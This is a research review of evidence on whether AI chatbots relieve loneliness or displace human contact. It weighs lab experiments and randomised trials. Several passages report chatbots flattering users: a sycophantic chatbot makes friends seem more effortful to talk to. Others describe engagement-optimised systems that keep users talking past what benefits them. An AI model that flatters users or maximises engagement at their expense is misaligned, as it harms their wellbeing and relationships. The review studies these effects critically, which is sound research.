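As impulse grows stronger, she reads more and benefits less. At 90%, a visit leaves her worse off than not visiting, so she stops visiting if she foresees this. A company that tracked only posts per visit would see that number rise steadily until she left. This happens in the model even though the platform is trying to make its users happy.

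In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement is not always a bad sign, because users also stay longer when a platform's posts become more useful, and are better off as a result. The model concerns posts rather than conversation, but a chatbot's replies could similarly keep a user talking longer than she intended.

### People may return because they feel disconnected

Research on Facebook suggests that people's reasons for using a product can differ from what they get out of it. In *A two-process view of Facebook use and relatedness need-satisfaction*, Sheldon, Abad and Hinsch (2011) measured feelings of connection and disconnection separately across four studies and found that frequent users reported more of both. The researchers propose that feeling disconnected drives people to Facebook as a way of coping, and that using it then rewards them with a feeling of connection.

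To test this, they had participants stay off Facebook for 48 hours. Feelings of connection fell, as expected if Facebook had been providing them. Feelings of disconnection did not change on average, which suggests that using Facebook had not been relieving them. Participants who came to feel more disconnected used Facebook more over the next 48 hours, when they could use it again, but changes in connection did not predict later use. In the last study, participants set a goal of using Facebook less, and those who had felt more disconnected at the start were less successful.

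Later studies are consistent with this but add little, because they are correlational. In *Burn or Balm*, a study of university students during the COVID-19 pandemic, both satisfied and frustrated needs for closeness were associated with heavier social media use. *Social Media Addiction during COVID-19-Mandated Physical Distancing* cites evidence linking frustrated needs to social media addiction.

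If chatbots work the same way, users could enjoy every conversation and keep coming back without becoming any less disconnected from people. Strong demand for a chatbot would then not show that it reduces the disconnection behind that demand. The comparison with Facebook is imperfect, because Facebook users are mostly in touch with people they know. A chatbot might therefore provide less connection, but it might also relieve disconnection better because it always replies.

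### Do dissatisfied users leave?

Users who get nothing out of a chatbot should eventually leave, and a company that depends on subscriptions loses money when they do. Training a chatbot to bring people back over months might therefore reward it for helping them, even if training it for long sessions does not.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) offers some support for this. On one content platform, users who saved items and explored topics in depth were more likely to keep returning, while heavy but shallow browsing was often a misleading sign that users would return. Companies that want to distinguish lasting interest from mere activity can evidently do so.

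But the same analysis found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, by about 2.2 hours when sessions over five minutes were counted as long. If long sessions satisfied people the way a large meal does, people should have stayed away longer. The data are observational, and keen users may have both longer sessions and shorter breaks, so this is only weak evidence against satiation.

The Facebook experiment by Allcott and colleagues is a bigger problem for the argument, because people had kept using a product that they were, on average, better off without. Deactivating Facebook improved their well-being on average, and afterwards they used it less and valued it less.

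Even if every dissatisfied user left, a company that selected for retention could still end up with a chatbot that makes people feel less lonely without giving them a bond, because those users would not feel dissatisfied and so would stay. Retention is probably a better target than minutes of use, but it measures only whether people feel that they benefit.

### Predictions that could fail

These inferences lead to predictions that researchers can test:

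1. If satiation causes displacement, people who have just talked to a chatbot that feels like company should seek less human contact, even when they have plenty of free time. It would count against this if they sought as much as usual, or if an equally long video game had the same effect.
2. If lost time causes displacement, people who give up a chatbot should spend some of the hours they gain with others. Hall, Johnson and Ross used a suitable design for social media, randomly assigning 135 people either to carry on as usual or to abstain for different periods. The prediction fails if all the extra time goes to television and other solitary activities.
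3. If chatbots replace requests for help, their users should ask friends and relatives for less, including users who treat the chatbot purely as a tool. Finding that they ask just as often would count against this.
4. If chatbots only quiet the feeling of loneliness, heavy users who see less of people should eventually show worse health or coping, even if they do not feel lonely. If they stayed well for years, that would suggest that the chatbot does meet the need.
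5. If practice helps, shy or isolated users should spend more time with people after some weeks of using a chatbot. The prediction fails if they become more confident but see no more of anyone.
6. If rewarding minutes favours unsatisfying chatbots, then of two equally appealing versions, isolated people should spend longer with the one that relieves loneliness more slowly. It would count against this if they spent longer with the one that relieves it faster.

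## Laboratory experiments: short contact with substitutes for company

If satiation causes displacement, people who have just had company from a chatbot should be less inclined to look for it elsewhere. Researchers can test this in an afternoon by randomly assigning some participants to talk to a chatbot, then asking everyone how lonely they feel and how much they want to see other people. Such an experiment can detect relief and a change in motivation, but it is too short to detect a habit or a lost friendship, since most friendships end only after repeated lapses in contact.

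### Photographs, television and gadgets

Psychologists studied substitutes for company long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 2005, Gardner, Pickett and Knowles wrote about "social snacking", in which people without company turn to reminders of it, such as a photograph of a friend or an old letter. Social surrogates like these are harmless if they only help people cope until they next have company, but satiation predicts that they will reduce people's desire for it.

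Researchers have since proposed many other surrogates. Troisi and Gabriel (2011), in *Chicken soup really is good for the soul*, mention television programmes, stories and celebrities, and argue that comfort food can also be a surrogate.

The best-known experiments concern television. *Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009) reported four studies. In the first, 701 undergraduates said that they turned to favourite programmes when they were lonely and felt less lonely while watching, according to the University at Buffalo. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but the later studies support them. When the researchers heightened participants' need to belong, they spent longer describing their favourite programmes, but not other programmes. In the last study, according to OnFiction (2009), a website about the psychology of fiction, people who thought about a favourite programme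 had fewer thoughts of being excluded than people who thought about watching television in general.

So the relief seems to come from particular characters and places that people know well. *When do real-world rejections motivate people to seek out symbolic social bonds* (2025) suggests that this is because evolution did not equip the human brain to tell people on a screen from people in the room. If so, a chatbot should work at least as well as a television character, because it can reply. But these findings don't show whether people are less likely to ring a friend after watching a favourite programme.

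Lonely people might also find it easier to believe that a machine cares about them, and in Baumeister and Leary's theory a bond depends partly on that belief. Epley, Akalis and colleagues reported in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) that lonelier people were more likely to see human qualities in gadgets. They then made some people feel lonely to test whether loneliness was the cause. In one experiment, Harvard students watched a film clip and then chose three of 14 traits to describe a pet, according to the Chicago Maroon. The clips came from *Cast Away*, about a man stranded alone on an island, the thriller *The Silence of the Lambs* and the comedy *Major League*, according to Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural*. Students who watched the *Cast Away* clip chose more traits such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic". The clip from *The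 Silence of the Lambs* had no such effect, so a bad mood alone does not explain the result.

Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* again found the link between loneliness and seeing gadgets as human, in 178 people, and found that thinking about a close, supportive relationship weakened this tendency. But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, found little or no link among 885 people. Their study deserves more weight because it was much larger and they had fixed their methods in advance. It did not repeat the experiments with film clips, but Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, notes that later experiments of that type also gave mixed results.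 One reviewer worried that participants had seen few human qualities in the gadgets, which would make any link hard to detect. Lonely people may still be quicker to believe in a chatbot's affection, since a chatbot that says it missed you is very different from an alarm clock, but this research gives little reason to assume so.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on whether chatbots relieve loneliness. In one, people recruited online spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to Jessie after the researchers told them they would be talking to a person. Everyone answered three questions about loneliness before and after, which gave a score out of 100.

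| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talked to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot clearly did better than 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that it did as well as a person and better than YouTube, but the groups are too small to establish either. Their statistics are compatible with the person being six or seven points better or worse than the chatbot, a difference as large as the drop in loneliness itself. The chatbot beat YouTube by 3.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

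The table also includes only 227 of the 601 people the researchers recruited. The researchers excluded about half of the recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when these people were included. In the group meant to believe that Jessie was a person, 63% guessed the truth, and the researchers excluded them too.

YouTube may have been a weak comparison, because participants could watch whatever they liked, whereas Derrick and colleagues found their effects only with favourite programmes. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), strengthens this part of the case with a further experiment. The researchers conclude from it that distraction and talking about oneself do not explain the relief on their own. The chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube or writing a journal did, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a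 summary of a seminar that De Freitas gave at a business school in Bangkok.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human partner was a stranger. Both people were typing to someone they had met a minute earlier and would never meet again. In Baumeister and Leary's theory, such a conversation does little to satisfy the need to belong, so a chatbot could match it without doing much to satisfy that need. The experiment did not compare chatbots with friends.

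However, Jessie ran on GPT-3, which is far less capable than today's language models. A current chatbot might well give more relief.

### A week of daily conversations

In a second experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked people to talk to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. A control group only reported each day how lonely they felt. In all, 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group completed the week.

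Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the conversations and 30.7 after them. It fell after every daily session, most sharply on the first day. After chatting, the users were on average about five points less lonely than the control group, though the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

The relief does not seem to have lasted until the next day. Users averaged 36.6 before chatting, so they were no less lonely at that point than the control group, which had no chatbot and scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring, as the researchers suggest. The gap between the groups did not grow, although one would expect it to if the conversations had been building a bond that people carried through the day.

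The published version describes the reductions in loneliness as "momentary". De Freitas goes further in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, writing that AI companions "can provide benefits characteristic of social bonds". The experiments show one such benefit, relief from loneliness. But feeling better for a while each day doesn't require a social bond, since a pleasant snack can have the same effect. A week is also too short to tell whether users' health or ability to cope suffers when they have little other company.

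Lonelier people gained more from the chatbot, according to the Sasin summary. This would be encouraging, but it is hard to establish from scores taken before and after. Someone who scores 80 has more room to fall than someone who scores 10. People who feel unusually bad when they first answer will also tend to feel better the second time, whatever they do in between.

### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think that the chatbot relieved loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, that is, understood and listened to with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots that ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. The first was the friendly Jessie, the second was a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional response, and the third could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar.

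Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the formal assistant, and did not fall with the third chatbot. People's ratings of how heard they felt followed the same order, at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100. They also thought Jessie was better at conversation in general, such as keeping track of what they had said. But in a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than conversation quality did.

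This is good evidence that a warm manner matters, because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot. But Jessie also had a human name and appeared to type, while the other two chatbots displayed messages about processing a request. The evidence that warmth reduces loneliness by making people feel heard is weaker. The researchers measured feeling heard after the conversation, at the same time as loneliness, so people who felt less lonely for some other reason may have rated the chatbot as a better listener.

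The experiment also does not show that companion apps relieve loneliness better than ChatGPT does, because the researchers had instructed their assistant to be formal and impersonal. The general-purpose assistants that most social users of AI talk to are usually much friendlier.

### Expectations and repeated questions

If a researcher asks how lonely you are, has you talk to a friendly chatbot, and then asks again, you can probably guess what she hopes to find. You may say you feel less lonely to be helpful, or you may actually feel less lonely because you expected to.

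In the 15-minute experiment, people's expectations were too pessimistic to explain the result. Before the conversation, they predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterwards. Their predictions averaged 43.6 points out of 100, but their actual ratings averaged 34.5. However, people also overestimated how lonely and disconnected they would feel after YouTube, by about as much.

Expectations are harder to rule out as a cause in the week-long experiment. A separate group of 246 people only imagined talking to the chatbot each day, and predicted that each conversation would reduce their loneliness by 4.4 points. The actual reduction was 5.9 points, so people who had never used the chatbot predicted about three-quarters of the benefit. They may have been good judges, but the expectation itself could also have produced some of the relief.

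To avoid asking about loneliness repeatedly, De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment in which they asked 713 people about it only after the conversation. Those who had talked to Jessie averaged 25.6, while those who had used the chatbot limited to sums, units and grammar averaged 36.9. This is the most convincing of the results. Most of the difference probably came from Jessie reducing loneliness, not from 15 minutes with the limited chatbot increasing it, because the same limited chatbot had left loneliness almost unchanged in the earlier experiment. Expectation may still have played some part, since participants could have guessed that a friendly chatbot was supposed to cheer them up.

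### Do people want less human company afterwards?

De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether people were less interested in human company after a chat, but Krämer, Lucas and colleagues (2018) had studied this question in *Social snacking with a virtual agent*, before large language models were in wide use. In the experiment, 79 people interacted with a virtual agent, an animated character on a screen. The agent's nonverbal behaviour was socially responsive for some of them, like a good listener who nods or smiles at the right moment, but not for the others. The researchers also measured how strongly each person felt the need to belong.

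On average, people felt no more rapport or connection with the responsive agent than with the unresponsive one. But meeting the responsive agent made people with a strong need to belong less willing to take part in social activities afterwards, while meeting the unresponsive one did not.

Satiation predicts this result, which is some of the most direct evidence for it. A few minutes with something that behaved like an attentive listener seems to have reduced the desire for company in the people who wanted it most. The result also suggests that how a system behaves matters more than its mere presence, as De Freitas and colleagues later found for loneliness.

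This is not strong evidence, though, because detecting an effect that appears only in some participants takes a large sample. If half of the 79 participants had a strong need to belong, only about 20 of that half met each version of the agent. An effect found in a subgroup after none was found in the whole sample is also more likely to be due to chance, unless the researchers predicted it beforehand. Finally, participants only reported how willing they were to socialise, and people who feel less willing may still do so later.

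A strong need to belong is also different from loneliness. A woman with a dozen close friends may have a strong need and satisfy it every day. If the agent reduces her interest in company for an hour, she loses little. The result would be more worrying if the experiment had shown it in people who were already isolated.

*Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria that found a similar pattern for chatbots. They asked 167 students to imagine that they were lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Some read about a chatbot that responded with empathy and emotional language, and others about one that gave generic replies. Those who imagined the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people. Feeling close to the chatbot statistically explained both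 effects.

In a second experiment, 350 other students imagined texting the chatbot or seeing it beside them in their room through augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real world. Imagining it in the room strengthened both effects. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes the harmful effect as a steeper fall in the desire for offline relationships.

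In both experiments, the students only imagined using a chatbot and said how they expected to feel. The results therefore show that students believe an empathetic chatbot would draw them away from people, a common worry that may have shaped their answers. People also predict their reactions to chatbots poorly, as the 15-minute experiment showed. These data don't support the word "destroy" in the headline of the first report, since nobody's social ties changed. The researchers did find Replika users online who wrote that they had little time left for their friends, but public posts can't show how common this is.

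An experiment with real conversations found a smaller effect on a narrower question. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and to name a friend, relative or partner they would normally discuss it with. Each person then discussed the situation with either a sycophantic chatbot, which actively affirmed their views, or a neutral one, which offered several perspectives.

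People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had already discussed the matter enough. They also expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them. The differences were about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation, respectively. If you picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 57% chance (50% would mean no difference) that the one who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed the matter enough. Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

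The result mainly supports the idea that chatbots displace requests for help, because these people had less reason to bring one particular problem to one particular person but had not lost interest in company. The greater effort they expected may matter more. If isolated people approach others only when they expect a welcome, as DeWall and colleagues suggest, then a chatbot that makes friends seem slow to understand could discourage them from trying. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it shows the effect of flattery but not whether a neutral conversation changes anything. In a longer study by the same team, three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others.

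Talking to a chatbot also makes people more willing to choose one next time. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI. Beforehand, people expected humans to be more supportive but also more judgemental. In two experiments, the researchers then ignored people's choices and randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with either a chatbot or another participant, each instructed to be supportive. They analysed data from 944 people who had shared an experience.

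People rated the chatbot's support above the human's only if they had asked for a chatbot. The results of De Freitas and colleagues may therefore not apply to someone who wants a friend but settles for a chatbot because nobody is free. Yet even people who had wanted a human became more willing to choose AI in future after talking to a chatbot. The effect did not depend on which company made the chatbot, since one experiment used a model from OpenAI and the other a model from Anthropic.

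People may become more willing to talk to a chatbot without losing interest in talking to people. The human alternative was again a stranger, and people who would choose a chatbot over a stranger might still prefer a friend or relative to both. Over 28 days of daily conversations, Shi and colleagues did find a shift away from humans as well as towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

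## Randomised trials: weeks with a chatbot, and weeks without one

An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether relief from loneliness builds up over time, or whether people gradually see less of their friends. Several research teams have therefore had people talk to a chatbot every day for two to four weeks, and one team paid regular users to stop using chatbots. The results seem to conflict. In one trial a chatbot did not reduce loneliness, in another it made people lonelier, and in a third people became less lonely while using one. Differences in what each team compared the chatbot with explain some of this apparent conflict.

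### A chatbot against a stranger, a journal and word games

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. They chose first-year students because moving to university puts people at risk of loneliness. One group texted a first-year student they did not know. Another chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like a caring friend. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All the students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

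Only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing. This fits the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which a chatbot reduced loneliness during each conversation but the relief did not seem to last until the next day.

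Sam's messages showed more empathy than those of the human partners, but students were more likely to reply with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot offers them no chance to give it. Baumeister and Leary cited similar evidence about friendship.

However, Li and colleagues did not randomly assign students to return care or withhold it, so something else may explain the difference. For example, a fellow first-year is going through the same upheaval, lives nearby and could become a friend. In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, where participants could not become friends with their human partners, those partners reduced loneliness by about as much as the chatbot did. To test whether returning care matters, researchers could add a chatbot that asks for support, or human partners who only listen.

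The trial could also have missed a small effect of the chatbot. With about 100 students in each group, it was likely to detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones if the analysis adjusted for each student's loneliness at the start. The researchers warn that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested Replika, a commercial companion, on a wider range of adults. They randomly assigned 183 people, with a median age of 32, to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Twelve people dropped out of the Replika group and 16 dropped out of the word-game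 group, leaving 155 for the analysis.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness at any point, or in satisfaction with their social lives, or in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. This makes a large effect over three weeks unlikely, but a trial of this size provides very little evidence about small ones. If Replika had changed loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, the trial would have had about a one in ten chance of detecting it.

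The groups did differ in their desire for company, which was higher among the Replika users. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged about 1.95 after one week and after two, while the word-game players averaged about 1.5. Satiation predicts the opposite, that people who chat with a companion every day will want less company. Perhaps the conversations reminded people of what they were missing.

This is only weak evidence against satiation. The difference had disappeared by day 21, and Guingrich and Graziano compared several outcomes at several times, so one or two differences could easily arise by chance. They also asked whether people wanted company, support or someone to talk to, but not whether they wanted these from a human, so some Replika users may have been thinking of Replika.

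The trial also bears on the disputed idea that lonely people are quicker to see human qualities in machines. Lonelier participants were no more likely than others to see Replika as humanlike, but participants who wanted company more at the start were more likely to. Users who saw it as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more. They did not score higher on social health, though, so they may simply have liked Replika more.

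In a survey four weeks after the researchers stopped paying participants, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued after the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game group. In Li and colleagues' trial, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. Long-term users of companion apps are therefore probably unusual, and we may learn little about them from trials that give a companion to people who did not ask for one.

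Another study of Replika did find that it reduced loneliness, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. But the participants' expectations may account for some of the reduction.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

Fang and colleagues ran a much larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or whatever they liked), which made nine groups. In the revised version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they report that neither the mode nor the topic significantly affected loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic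 use of it.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the same trial, reports that participants on average became less lonely but also socialised less over the four weeks. Both changes would be expected if ChatGPT had satisfied some of their need for company. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, loneliness also fell over a week in the control group, which had no chatbot. Bad weather or a busy month at work could have reduced socialising in all nine groups.

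People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less, and were more dependent on it. Participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes, so usage time was not randomised and reverse causation is possible. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations were also small.

Letting people choose how long they talked also makes it harder to compare voice with text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* found less loneliness among voice users than among text users after adjusting for time spent. But being assigned to use voice may itself change how long people talk. Suppose almost everyone enjoys a half-hour conversation by voice, while only very lonely people will type for half an hour. Among people who talked for half an hour, the voice users would then be less lonely even if voice had no effect on loneliness. Comparing the groups without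 adjusting for time spent avoids this problem, and the revised paper found no significant difference between them in that comparison.

This trial lacked a group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik included one as a control in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), and asked another group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Their trial included 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

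The people who talked to the chatbot ended up lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They ate more dinners alone and, as Osmonbekov reports, spent less time with friends and family. Yet they generally found the conversations pleasant. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot each day and still be worse off at the end of the month, as Sheldon and colleagues' work on Facebook would suggest.

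Fréget and colleagues describe the effects as "consistently adverse" in their abstract but do not give their size there. The effects may have been statistically significant but very small, because the trial was designed to detect small effects. In their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers aimed for 8,000 people to complete the trial, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of just 0.06 of a standard deviation.

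The effect on people who followed the instructions was probably larger than the average effect. The main analysis in the plan compares everyone the researchers asked to talk to AI with everyone they did not ask, which preserves the benefit of random assignment but includes people who ignored the request. If only half the group changed their behaviour, the effect on that half would be about twice the average. According to the abstract, the request substantially increased personal use of AI, but participants kept their own private record of the days they complied, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

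Dropout could also distort the result. Sociable people in the AI group might get bored of the daily task and skip the final survey, while sociable people in the control group, who had no task, filled it in. The AI group would then look lonelier even if nobody's loneliness had changed. The researchers expected about a fifth of participants to drop out. In a pilot with 1,000 people, the two groups dropped out at similar rates, and the researchers planned to check how much uneven dropout could alter the results.

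Satiation does not explain these findings well. If a chatbot had satisfied people's need for company, they might eat alone more often, but they should not feel lonelier. Lost time is not a convincing explanation either, because the plan required only a brief conversation each day.

The plan suggests two other possibilities. Talking about personal matters every day may lead people to dwell on their problems, and a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel may make them less willing to repair the relationship. Fréget told Fortune that such conversations might leave someone "slightly less inclined to go out". Ibrahim and colleagues found that people expected a friend or relative to be harder work after talking to a flattering chatbot, which fits the second possibility.

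If dwelling on problems is the cause, a diary might do the same harm. The trial had no group that wrote about personal matters without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the topic. Li and colleagues did compare their chatbot with a journal and found that neither did better, but the journal entries were only one sentence a day, which leaves little room for dwelling on problems.

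### Does being told to confide in AI resemble choosing to?

In Kirk and colleagues' UK survey, only 4% of people used AI daily for company or support, so most people in the French trial probably wouldn't have confided in it every day if they hadn't been asked to. Shi and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot's support above a stranger's only if they had asked for a chatbot, so people who have to use one may benefit less.

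The French trial is still a good test of the question it was designed to answer, which was whether generative AI deserves its promotion as a remedy for loneliness. Its participants were much like someone whom a doctor or an advertisement persuades to try confiding in ChatGPT. They were less like someone who has talked to the same Replika character every night for three years. That person may get more out of the conversations because she chose them, but she may also lose more because they take up hours rather than minutes.

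A smaller trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, gives a more favourable picture of assigned use. The researchers encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The chatbot group became more attached to the chatbot, but also said they increasingly liked spending time with other people. They could like company more without seeing people more often, however. The French trial deserves much more weight because it was far larger and its participants reported how many meals they ate alone and how often they met friends and relatives.

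### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can avoid the problem of assigned use by recruiting people who already use chatbots and asking some of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. The design follows the experiments in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook.

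A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from other devices. The researchers offered $80 for completing the two weeks and $5.71 for the single day. Among those who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

All the effects in the table are in standard deviations and compare the two-week group with the one-day group. The last row comes from a survey two weeks after the break.

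| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | Yes |
| Daily number of social interactions | 0.15 | Yes |
| Daily time spent socialising | 0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |

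Giving up AI for two weeks made people slightly less lonely and increased their contact with others. According to the abstract, they also spent more time socialising. The average difference in socialising time was not statistically significant, but it grew significantly during the break. General well-being and emotional state did not change significantly.

The effect on loneliness is small, at 0.10 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would have about a 53% chance of being less lonely than the other. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to nearly 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate from two weeks later is 0.16, but it is just as uncertain, so the increase does not show that the benefit grew.

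Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 of a standard deviation. When true effects are much smaller than a trial can reliably detect, the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too large, because chance has usually inflated them. The true effect on loneliness may therefore be even smaller than 0.10. The researchers had planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but their main analysis used all five. They report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates.

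More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than out of the two-week group (14%), probably because the one-day group had less money to gain by staying. If busy, sociable people were more likely to drop out, the remaining one-day group would look lonelier and less sociable than it should. The researchers corrected for uneven dropout and again got similar results, but could correct only for characteristics they had measured.

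Participants knew whether they were giving up AI, and some may have expected a healthier social life as a result, which could have influenced their answers. Two weeks after the break, people who had taken the longer one reported less AI use than the others, by 0.43 of a standard deviation. But the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. The comparison is imperfect because not everyone shared their records, but some people may have reported the change they thought they should have made. They could have done the same when reporting on their loneliness and social lives.

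The persistence of the effect is also a little puzzling. If AI use makes people lonelier, the benefit of a break should fade once they start using AI again. It might last if they had revived friendships or got used to asking people for help. The same result would also appear if the break had mainly changed how people described themselves.

OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation. According to the paper, the company had no role in the design or analysis. The main result is also unlikely to be one the company wanted.

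### Displacement without satiation

For 84% of participants, productivity was the most frequent purpose of using AI. A fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. It is therefore unlikely that people had been seeing less of each other mainly because ChatGPT satisfied their need to belong. The other two routes to displacement, lost time and fewer requests for help, fit this group better.

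Participants' accounts support both routes to some extent. After the two weeks, 7.7% of the written answers described turning to people for something the participant would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Both shares are low, and 42% reported little or no change in social life, but an average effect this small could easily come from a minority of people.

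The effect of giving up AI on loneliness did not depend on how long people had used it each day, which suggests that lost time was not the main route. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Perhaps it takes months of using ChatGPT before people stop turning to family or friends for help, such as asking a brother about a strange noise in the car. But people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

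The trial also casts doubt on the idea that AI gives people more time for each other by speeding up their work. If it did, people who gave it up should have worked longer and had less time to socialise. But their working hours did not change significantly, and they saw more people.

In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues looked at whether changes in people's social lives after one week could explain how lonely they were at the end of the trial. More time socialising and greater satisfaction with it both seemed to explain part of the break's effect on loneliness, with satisfaction explaining more. This is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the break from AI, and people who feel less lonely for another reason may also go out more and enjoy it more.

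### Why the trials differ

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 first-year students | Chatbot, human stranger or journal | 2 weeks | Only texting a stranger reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No difference in loneliness or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Different ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No effect of the assigned conditions |
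| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Daily personal conversations or usual behaviour | 4 weeks | More loneliness and more dinners alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 14 days or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Less loneliness and more contact after giving up AI |

The control activity determines what a trial can find. A chatbot that does as well as a journal may still do worse than a human being, as in Li and colleagues' trial. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games, which take up about as much time, so their comparison largely cancels out any effect of lost time. Fang and colleagues gave all nine groups the same chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues compared more and less relationship-seeking versions, so neither trial would reveal an effect that all its groups shared. Of the five trials, only the French one and the one by Zhao and colleagues compare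 more AI use with less while leaving people free to fill the rest of their day, which is the comparison that matters most for displacement.

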